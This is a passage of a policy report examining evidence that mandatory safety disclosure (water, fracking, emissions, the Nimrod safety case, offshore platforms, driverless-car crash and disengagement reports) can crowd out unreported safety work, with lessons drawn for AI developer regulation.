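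Households can rarely switch to another water supplier, so the loss of customers is unlikely to explain the improvement. Suppliers may have wanted to avoid complaints or pressure from local politicians. In a later multi-state study, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found that the basic duty to disclose had a more robust effect on violations than the extra duties to mail the report or post it online. This fits the evidence from heart surgery that concern for reputation can change behaviour even if customers do not leave.

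Both studies measure violations, which the reports disclose. A supplier that tested its water more carefully but postponed pipe repairs would do well on this measure, at least until the pipes failed. The results are good evidence that disclosure improved the reported aspects of water safety, but they don't show whether suppliers diverted effort from maintenance or from contaminants that had no legal limit.

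Research on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, comes closer to measuring the harm itself. In fracking, a company pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas, and the wastewater can pollute nearby rivers. From about 2010, many states required operators to disclose, for each new well, their drilling activity and the chemicals in their fluids, according to IESE Business School. The rules set no new limits on pollution.

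Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, studied surface-water concentrations of four salts that indicate pollution from fracking. After the disclosure rules took effect, concentrations fell by 9% to 14% (9% to 17% in another version of the paper). Operators did not drill significantly less, so most of the improvement came from less pollution per well. They also spilled wastewater less often.

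Operators had to report what they pumped into the ground, but the study measured river pollution, which they could not reduce by rewording a form or swapping one listed chemical for another. The fall in salts and spills is therefore evidence that disclosure also improved practices operators did not have to report. The improvement was largest where local media and activists were strong. Activists who learned from the forms where a company was drilling could then watch its other activities there, including how it handled wastewater.

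AI disclosure could work the same way if a published framework led journalists or researchers to examine a developer's other practices. But a developer's internal practices are harder to check than a river, which anyone can sample. The salts also measure only one kind of damage, and operators could have become more careful with water but less careful about leaks into the air.

### Power plants above and below the reporting threshold

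Nursing homes that neglected unreported care shifted effort between tasks within one building. A company with several sites can also move harm to a site that the reporting rule does not cover, which environmental economists call leakage. Every published figure can then improve without any reduction in total harm.

From 2010, the American Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required any facility that emitted at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report its emissions, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then published in a searchable form. The program did not require facilities to emit less. Smaller facilities were mostly exempt from reporting, which made leakage possible, because companies could shift emissions to facilities that did not have to report them.

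*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studies power plants because the government already held emissions data for plants above and below the threshold. Like the mine records, those data were public but hard to use. The main sample covers 2,055 plants burning coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018, and the main measure is carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity.

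| Comparison | Estimated change in emission rate | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that had to report, against other plants | −7% | 1% level |
| Companies with a reporting plant, averaged over all their plants | +15% or +7% | Not significant |
| Those companies' plants that did not have to report | +56% or +25% | 5% or 10% level |

The 56% and 25% in the lower rows come from different ways of adjusting for differences between companies. Both are logarithmic estimates and correspond to actual increases of about 74% and 28%.

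Reporting plants reduced their emission rates, but Yang and colleagues found that companies' overall rates did not fall. They conclude that companies cleaned up the plants they had to report on and let emissions rise at the others. A later version of the study has the same conclusion. If this is right, the programme clearly caused crowding out, and researchers who looked only at reporting plants would have counted it as a success.

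The evidence for leakage is weaker than that for the 7% fall. Companies with no reporting plant account for only about 50 of the 744 yearly observations in the company-level analysis, so the comparison depends on very few firms. The 95% confidence interval for the more conservative company-level estimate runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 24%, so whole companies could have improved nearly as much as their reporting plants did.

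Small plants also emit too little to cancel the reduction. Suppose a company has four reporting plants that emit 500,000 tons each and two exempt plants that emit 12,000 tons each. If every plant keeps producing the same amount of electricity, a 7% cut in the reporting plants' emission rates removes 140,000 tons. A 74% increase in the exempt plants' rates, the higher of the two estimates, adds about 18,000 tons.

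| | Before (tons) | After (tons) | Change (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reporting plants | 2,000,000 | 1,860,000 | −140,000 |
| Two exempt plants | 24,000 | 41,800 | +17,800 |
| Whole company | 2,024,000 | 1,901,800 | −122,200 |

The exempt plants offset only about an eighth of the reduction, so the company's emissions still fall by 6%. They could not offset much more, because a plant that reaches 25,000 tons must start reporting. Such leakage may well have happened, but it is unlikely to explain why Yang and colleagues found no improvement at the company level.

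Leakage can also distort the estimate for reporting plants. If companies let their exempt plants become dirtier, and those plants are in the comparison group, the reporting plants will look better by contrast. Yang and colleagues checked for this by removing exempt plants owned by companies with reporting plants, and the estimated fall shrank only slightly, to 6.4%.

Another possible explanation for the fall is cheap natural gas. Coal and oil plants that had to report were more likely than exempt ones to change their main fuel, and gas became cheaper relative to coal in those years. Yang and colleagues reply that the threshold was arbitrary, so a plant just above it should have had no more reason to switch than one just below. But they compare all the plants on each side of the threshold, and large plants may have gained more from switching.

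Other research on the programme is also mixed. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that industrial facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. They seem to have compared themselves with their peers and worried about future laws, while measuring emissions had no apparent effect on its own. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues looked at whole companies and found that those under the programme improved their carbon intensity more than others did, but not their absolute emissions. The improvement in intensity counts against complete leakage, though a company can pollute less per unit of output without polluting less overall.

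Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang show in *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that mandatory emissions disclosure can, in theory, cause leakage even when the mandate is otherwise justified.

The state AI laws also have a threshold, set at 10^26 training operations. A developer could run its riskier projects on models just below the threshold and publish reassuring reports about the models above it. This exemption may allow more harm than the one for power plants. The 25,000-ton threshold applies to the harm itself, so an exempt plant can only do a little damage, whereas computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A small model trained specifically for biology or hacking might pose more risk than a larger general one.

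### Chemicals that are not on the list

A company can also switch to harmful substances that the rule does not cover. A 1986 law requires American manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory that replaces a listed chemical with an unlisted one will report lower releases, whether or not the replacement is safer.

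The list has had gaps. In 2014 a research institute petitioned the EPA to add 25 chemicals, according to the EPA's page on the petition. In November 2022 the agency added 12 chemicals that available data showed were moderately to highly toxic to humans, highly toxic to aquatic life, or both, according to its *Final Rule*. Until then, a factory could have improved its published record by switching from a listed chemical to one of these 12.

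It is much less clear whether factories did this because of the inventory. An EPA summary of solvent substitutions that factories reported to the inventory between 2005 and 2020 confirms that factories do replace chemicals. But the inventory is meant to encourage switches to safer solvents, and a factory might also change solvents because of price, a customer's request or a different regulation. To show that reporting pushed factories towards harmful unlisted chemicals, a researcher would need data on those chemicals from before and after the rule, but the inventory covers only listed chemicals. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against this kind of displacement.

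Pollution that shifts between air and water is easier to observe, since the inventory covers releases to both. For example, a wet scrubber in a factory smokestack often turns air pollution into wastewater (*Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution*, 2019). If the factory were judged only on its air emissions, it would appear to have solved the problem. In 1990 Congress expanded the inventory to give the public a fuller view of how each facility manages its waste, which makes such shifts harder to hide.

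In AI, the closest equivalent to an unlisted chemical is a harm outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could move staff from testing for fraud or bad medical advice to testing for biological weapons risks, and its model reports would show only the improvement.

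## Safety documents and the loss of a Nimrod aircraft

Mine owners and power companies had to report figures, which researchers could compare with injuries or emissions, but AI developers mostly have to write prose, such as safety frameworks. The closest older equivalent to these documents is the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. British rules require safety cases in several hazardous industries, including offshore oil and military aviation.

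The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case lists the hazards, states how likely and serious each one is, and shows how it is controlled. For example, the claim that a fire in one part of an aircraft is very unlikely might rest on the claims that fuel can't get in and that nothing there is hot enough to ignite it. Each claim needs evidence, such as leak records or temperature measurements. The manual also distinguishes the argument from the report that summarises it, because an organisation can produce a report without having a sound argument.

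### What the Nimrod document missed

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry, and the British government published its report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

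Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, run into a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the overflow valve and the duct were both working as designed. A mechanic looking for broken parts would therefore not have found the danger. A safety case is meant to find such dangers by considering parts like the valve and the duct together.

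The Nimrod fleet had one, completed in March 2005. The Military Aviation Authority lists several places where it was wrong about the aircraft.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
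| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The document also omitted the danger from the overflow valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it and re-enter the fuselage further back. It did list the risk of a fire at the duct, as Hazard H73, but the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left that hazard "Open" and "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The company left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

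### Who wrote it and who signed it

The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished its part and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

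Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, knew the safety case existed. Those who did would have struggled to read it, because only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access.

Haddon-Cave judged that paperwork had replaced analysis because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. They searched for old design documents that would confirm this instead of looking for reasons to doubt it. For example, anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected the error about when the duct was in use, but the people writing the safety documents worked without them.

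A document like this can lower safety effort even if writing it takes no resources. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the false claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire in that bay. In the multitask model's terms, such reassurance lowers the reward for unreported work.

The paperwork also reassured auditors. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the review's chapter on money and reorganisation, quotes a February 2004 audit that called the Nimrod team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust". In September 2005, auditors praised the team's handling of its electronic hazard log. They had checked the team's procedures but not whether its conclusions about the aircraft were right. The Illinois audits of AI developers could have the same limitation.

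### Paperwork or budget cuts?

*A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, on the website Human Factors 101, concludes from the review that the safety case diverted resources from managing safety. Consultants charged more than £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case, enough to pay for a good deal of engineering. But the second safety case came later, so its cost can't explain what went wrong with the first.

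The first one cost about £100,000 a year. The Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service, had set itself a target of cutting its costs by 20%, or £1.863 billion, by 2005/06. If about 100 project teams had shared that saving equally, each would have had to save roughly £19 million, more than 40 times the cost of the Nimrod safety case. Teams varied in size, so this comparison shows only the difference in scale.

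The review also describes safety work that disappeared for reasons unrelated to the safety case:

- In 2004 the organisation merged its technical support for land, sea and air to save posts. This severely reduced its ability to analyse maintenance data, including records of Nimrod defects.
- Regular reviews in which the RAF's chief engineer questioned senior officers about each type of aircraft ended after his post was abolished in 2000.
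- The RAF lost more than half of its flight safety staff in the years after a reorganisation in 1996.

The first of these losses matters most here, because nobody was tracking the trend in Nimrod fuel leaks. If engineers had left that work to write the safety case, it would be a clear example of crowding out. The review instead blames financial pressure and staff cuts.

Other priorities displaced safety work, including work on the safety case itself. The leader of the Nimrod team and a senior colleague were so busy with savings, reorganisation and support contracts that they gave the safety case too little time. The November 2003 letter setting out the leader's duties had 31 paragraphs, and the last dealt with responsibility for airworthiness.

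General Sir Sam Cowan, who set the 20% target, disputed part of this account. He told the inquiry that the target was "aspirational", that no budget cuts followed directly from it, and that staff would assess the risk of each change separately. Haddon-Cave rejected this, finding that people throughout the organisation treated the target as an order and spent a lot of time looking for savings. Even if Cowan was right about the budgets, the search for savings would still have taken up managers' attention.

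A little evidence suggests that legal duties added to the strain. In 1998 an RAF review team warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod force, including "legislative" demands. But the safety case can't have taken much time from the staff at Kinloss, since most had never heard of it. The people who spent time on it were mainly at BAE Systems and in the ministry's project team.

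The review therefore gives much better evidence that the safety case falsely reassured people than that writing it used up resources. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. His inquiry examined one fleet after a disaster and was not designed to measure crowding out. It couldn't establish what BAE Systems' engineers would have done if they had not been writing the document.

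### Safety cases on offshore platforms

British oil and gas platforms have a longer record. In July 1988 a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators prepare a safety case for every installation and submit it to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. According to the UK government's notes on the rules, a company that operates an installation without an accepted safety case commits an offence. This duty is much stronger than a disclosure mandate because HSE can reject an unconvincing safety case.

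An early evaluation estimated that the regime had reduced risk by about 70%, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, in which HSE assessed its own regulations, acknowledges that other factors also contributed, including the industry's own response to Piper Alpha.

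The spending figures are better evidence about crowding out. Complying with the safety case regulations cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, and implementing all of Cullen's recommendations cost £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. About 80% of that larger sum went on hardware, which leaves roughly £500 million for everything else. If the larger sum included the safety case costs, at least £700 million of those costs must have gone on hardware. On these estimates, operators rebuilt parts of their platforms as well as writing documents.

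Later evidence points the same way but is hard to interpret. Acheampong and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen noted that managers believed in the regime although researchers had barely tested its effect on safety. After accounting for the age and type of installation, they found that leaks of oil and gas fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, Energy Voice reported. That is a fall of about 40% over 16 years.

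Measurement of the decline began only after the regulations were in force, and the regulations covered the whole British industry, so there are no earlier figures or exempt platforms for comparison. Better technology could explain some or all of the trend. The problem had not gone away by 2018. Shortly before the 30th anniversary of Piper Alpha, HSE warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.

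Offshore safety cases have also grown. A UK government review of the 2015 version of the regulations still judged the regime the most effective way to control major offshore hazards, but reported that new European requirements for specific information had apparently made the documents larger. Each added item may have been useful, but a longer document makes it harder to find the few hazards that could destroy a platform.

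### Work done in the name of safety

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers a more general explanation of how organisations can put a lot of effort into safety without becoming safer. It defines "safety work" as activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and the "safety of work" as the prevention of injury. Completing a risk assessment is safety work whether or not it prevents an accident.

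They divide safety work into four kinds, which a critical post, SafetyRisk's *Smoke Screen Safety*, lists:

- **Social:** affirming that the organisation values safety.
- **Demonstrated:** proving to outsiders that the organisation is safe.
- **Administrative:** setting and following safety rules.
- **Physical:** changing the workplace itself.

A safety case written for a regulator is demonstrated safety work. The safety case may lead to physical changes, as it seems to have done offshore, or to none, as with the Nimrod's bay. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. A critic writing on SafetyRisk objects that their four kinds of safety work leave out helping people deal with risk, which the critic considers most important.

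The 2019 paper sets out a model and does not measure how much safety work is wasted. A companion study, *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), provides evidence about daily practice from close study of safety professionals at work. These professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, found it difficult to make physical changes within their organisations, and often couldn't state the objective of a task. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the managers' objectives came first.

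This fits the Nimrod story well, but it doesn't show that documents crowd out better work. If managers block physical changes, giving safety staff less paperwork might not lead to more of them. An ethnography also can't show how many accidents would have happened if the staff had worked differently. The researchers acknowledge this gap. In notes from their podcast collected by My Podcast Data, they are "fairly sure" that much safety work has some effect, "but we don't know which bits".

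### What writing can add

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, because their structure makes engineers analyse and anticipate risks. The record of hazard H73 partly supports this view. Writing the hazard log identified the fatal risk and showed that it was unresolved. The failure came afterwards, when BAE Systems hid the number of open hazards and the ministry's team closed H73 without good evidence.

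Written arguments also remain available after the people who made them have left. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) gives this as a reason for safety cases in its guidance, because its staff change posts often and large organisations lose track of why they made decisions. This reason could also apply to AI developers, whose researchers move between companies.

Timing affects whether a gap leads to a repair. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose advice appears in the Military Aviation Authority's manual, recommends starting a safety case while engineers can still change the design. If they start later, fixing a serious flaw may require an expensive redesign, which tempts the people writing the safety case to explain the flaw away. Kelly also wants someone with the right skills to challenge the safety case's argument, as QinetiQ was supposed to do for the Nimrod.

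Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming safety. These changes would probably make the documents more accurate but take more time from the staff who have the least to spare. Outsourcing the Nimrod safety case saved the engineers at Kinloss that work, but the document then lacked what they knew about the duct.

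## Crash and failure reports for driverless cars

California has required incident reports on driverless cars since 2014, when it first issued rules for testing them on public roads. These are probably the longest-running mandatory incident reports for an AI product. They were read much more widely than the Nimrod's safety case, which hardly anyone at the aircraft's base knew existed, because journalists and investors used them each year to rank companies. The federal government began requiring crash reports in 2021.

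### What developers have to report

Under California's original rules, companies testing driverless cars had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how many miles the cars drove themselves and how often they disengaged. A disengagement meant that automated driving ended because the system detected a failure or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies did not have to report on simulations or cars already in commercial service.

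The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reports mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real faults and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures instead, a narrower category that stakeholders had asked for.

Companies file federal crash reports under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) served on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring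 incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). An amendment that August changed little. The next amendment, from May 2023, set a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It gives companies five days to report serious crashes and lets them leave out some minor ones, so a fall in the number of reports after that date need not mean fewer crashes. These are the main duties for driverless cars in December 2026:

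| Report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, serious crash | A death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow-away | 5 days after notice |
| Federal, other crash | Damage above $1,000, or any damage if the driverless car was the only vehicle or struck something | 15th of the next month |
| California, system failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Middle of the next month |
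| California, immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Middle of the next month |
| California, hard braking in tests | A sudden loss of about 7 mph or more on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph | 30th of the next month |

California also requires monthly mileage figures and a copy of each federal crash report. The monthly requirements began around late August, 120 days after the rules took effect.

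The federal reporting period starts when a company receives any notice of a crash, even an unverified news story or customer complaint. A company therefore gains less by not looking for incidents than it would under California's AI law, where the period starts at discovery. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

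### A better figure from the same car

Most rankings used the number of test miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies have identical software, which needs a human to take over once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 10,000 miles on a highway. In the first year, both drive 50,000 miles on each kind of road. In the second year, Company A moves most of its testing to highways. Company B keeps the same routes but recreates each takeover in a simulator and reports only those where the simulated car would have crashed.

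| | Both companies, year 1 | Company A, year 2 | Company B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City miles | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Highway miles | 50,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Actual takeovers | 55 | 19 | 55 |
| Reported takeovers | 55 | 19 | 15 |
| Miles per reported takeover | 1,818 | 5,263 | 6,667 |

Company A's figure nearly triples and Company B's more than triples, although neither car is safer. If a company instead drove 90,000 miles in the city and 10,000 on highways, its figure would fall to about 1,100, even if it learned more from the harder city roads.

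#### How companies counted

In HackerNoon's *Why Miles per Disengagement Misses the Point*, the driverless truck developer Starsky Robotics describes a misleading rise in its own miles per disengagement. The company displayed the figure on a status board, and managers made it clear that investors cared about it. The figure rose for several weeks, until the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had been leaving the system on whenever no other traffic was in danger, thinking this helped the company.

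Pressure to improve the figure went beyond encouraging gaming and weakened a real precaution, because the driver was there to take over when the truck behaved badly. The pressure came from investors, not a reporting law, but California's reports gave investors that figure for every company that tested there.

Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, argued in 2020 that California's reports were leading companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over only as a courtesy to other motorists. Vogt had an interest in making these arguments, since Cruise did much of its testing on San Francisco's crowded streets.

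Companies also did not all report the same things, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the figures "messy". *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* says that more sophisticated teams recreated takeovers in a simulator to see what would have happened if the human had not taken over. This is useful engineering, and it does not prove that any team left harmless takeovers out of its official count the way Company B did. The California DMV now requires companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts, so they can no longer omit a failure because a simulation showed it was harmless.

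The companies' public statements were not always consistent. In a 2019 blog post, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, publicised a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. But it has also said that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*.

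The industry's lowest disengagement rate fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that this rate can also fall because test drivers come to trust the car or because the company changes the threshold at which the system disengages. Disengagements are also only loosely linked to harm. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements.

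The evidence of gaming shows that the figure was easy to improve without making a car safer. However, much of that evidence comes from companies that disliked the measure, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement was real.

### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

In 2022 Cruise, which General Motors controlled, reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles, the lowest rate among California's leading developers. The next year it lost permission to run cars without drivers in the state.

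In August 2023, before the crash that ended Cruise's service, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could formally sanction Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permit, so it instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV said the video Cruise showed it ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to show the full recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early written crash reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order are harder to excuse because they left out the dragging.

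The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which it admitted giving NHTSA a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, which was probably small compared with the cost of losing the permits.

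Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision. Vogt, by then chief executive, resigned. The company dismissed nine other leaders, cut about a quarter of its staff and hired a new chief safety officer. It later resumed some driving with humans at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

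The reporting duty alone doesn't explain these changes. A woman had been seriously injured, the software had a dangerous flaw, and regulators could take the cars off the road. But the duty required the federal crash report that Cruise falsified, and without that report the authorities would have had a weaker case against the company.

A company that reported promptly could also lose its permit. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit soon after learning of the crash. NHTSA traced the failure to a software error involving tiny rounding differences. Pony.ai had already corrected the error, and it recalled the three affected cars. By late 2022 it could test again with a safety driver. Concealment harmed Cruise far more than prompt reporting harmed Pony.ai, but only because the authorities found out.

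### What the crash reports have taught researchers

The federal reports count crashes but not miles, so a company with a large fleet can look dangerous because it drives more. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that neither these reports nor California's disengagement reports are enough on their own to rank companies by safety.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. An early comparison by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. It found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The paper also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage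 claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population.

Waymo's latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. A company's analysis of its own cars deserves some caution, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found fewer crashes. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the institute's 2026 study put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

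Jang used another method, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company that files federal reports. Jang collected data on 2,450 crashes and compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into other vehicles about 12 times for every 100 times that other vehicles ran into them.

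That last result could make the driverless cars look safer than they are if they brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. But NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after the company changed its software in a recall. California's new braking reports should help detect the problem earlier.

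#### Written descriptions and tick boxes

Each federal report combines fixed fields with a description written by the company. Jang used an AI model to classify the crashes from the descriptions alone, then compared the results with the fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in seven of these. Jang attributes the gap to how operators frame events.

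The descriptions also left out facts that companies had recorded elsewhere on the same form. At least 46% of the descriptions of crashes for which a company named a police agency didn't mention one, and at least 18% of the descriptions of crashes with an airbag deployment didn't mention the deployment. The companies weren't hiding these facts, since anyone could read them in the other fields, but someone who read only the descriptions would have thought many of the crashes less serious. AI safety frameworks have few such fields that readers could use to check the prose.

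Even the fixed fields can be misleading. Waymo records that a driverless car had no driver, while Cruise recorded a remote driver, so a search for "no driver" finds almost only Waymo's cars. Tow-aways are a poor guide to a crash's severity because companies often tow a car that can't restart its automated system, even if it has little damage. NHTSA says companies sometimes confused driverless systems with driver assistance under earlier versions of the order.

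### Safety work outside the reports

None of these studies measures whether reporting changed what developers spent on safety. They compare crashes, takeovers or insurance claims, and the reporting rules don't require companies to disclose safety budgets or staff numbers. Reporting could have helped keep Waymo's crash rate low, but a taxi company already has strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. The federal order also applied to 108 companies at once, which left few similar developers outside it for comparison.

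Stranded cars are the closest thing to a test of what happens to problems that companies don't have to report. A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane may delay an ambulance without hitting anything, so the incident would not appear in a crash report. It would not appear in a disengagement report either, because those did not cover cars in commercial service. According to the Assembly's overview, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

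During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

Developers may have given the problem of stranded cars less attention because it didn't count against them in the reports. The problem may equally have grown because there were far more driverless taxis on the road, or because nobody had prepared the software for a city without traffic lights. California's immobilisation reports will show whether stranded cars become rarer from now on, but there are no official counts from before reporting became mandatory to compare them with.

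## Reporting combined with minimum standards and liability

Cruise falsified a crash report, but California was still able to stop its driverless service in the state by suspending its permits. Few industries rely on reporting alone. Nursing homes, for example, have their quality scores published, but they must also meet minimum standards, pass inspections and answer lawsuits from injured residents. Using several tools on the same firms, known as multi-instrument regulation, could limit crowding out if one tool protects the work that another leads firms to neglect.

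Reporting, minimum standards and liability affect different firms and different kinds of work. Reporting works through customers, investors and embarrassment, so it mostly influences firms with a reputation to lose. A minimum standard changes the behaviour of the worst firms, because the others already meet it. Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, whichever part of its work was at fault, so it can reach work that no report or standard covers.

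### Why set a minimum?

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) gives the classic argument for minimum standards, which starts with a market where buyers can't tell good sellers from bad. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller of quality q won't accept a price below q, while buyers value the product at 1.5q, so every sale would benefit both sides. But buyers know only the average quality on offer, and pay 1.5 times that. If everyone sells, the average is 0.5 and the price is 0.75, so sellers with quality above 0.75 leave. The average and the price then drop, more good sellers leave, and the market collapses.

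A minimum quality of m prevents this. If the best remaining seller has quality t, the price is 1.5(m + t)/2. That seller is just willing to stay when the price equals t, so t = 3m. With a minimum of 0.2, sellers between 0.2 and 0.6 stay in business. With a minimum of one-third, every seller above the minimum stays. Raising the minimum beyond one-third only excludes sellers whose products buyers would have been glad to have.

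If reports showed buyers each seller's true quality, all the sellers could trade without a minimum standard. In this model, reporting and standards are therefore alternatives, and a standard is useful only for the aspects of quality that reports don't show.

Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) finds that minimum standards can help buyers even when they are fully informed about quality. In its model, two firms choose very different levels of quality to avoid competing hard on price. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve. The other firm also improves to stay ahead, but the gap still narrows, so they compete harder on price and buyers get more quality for their money.

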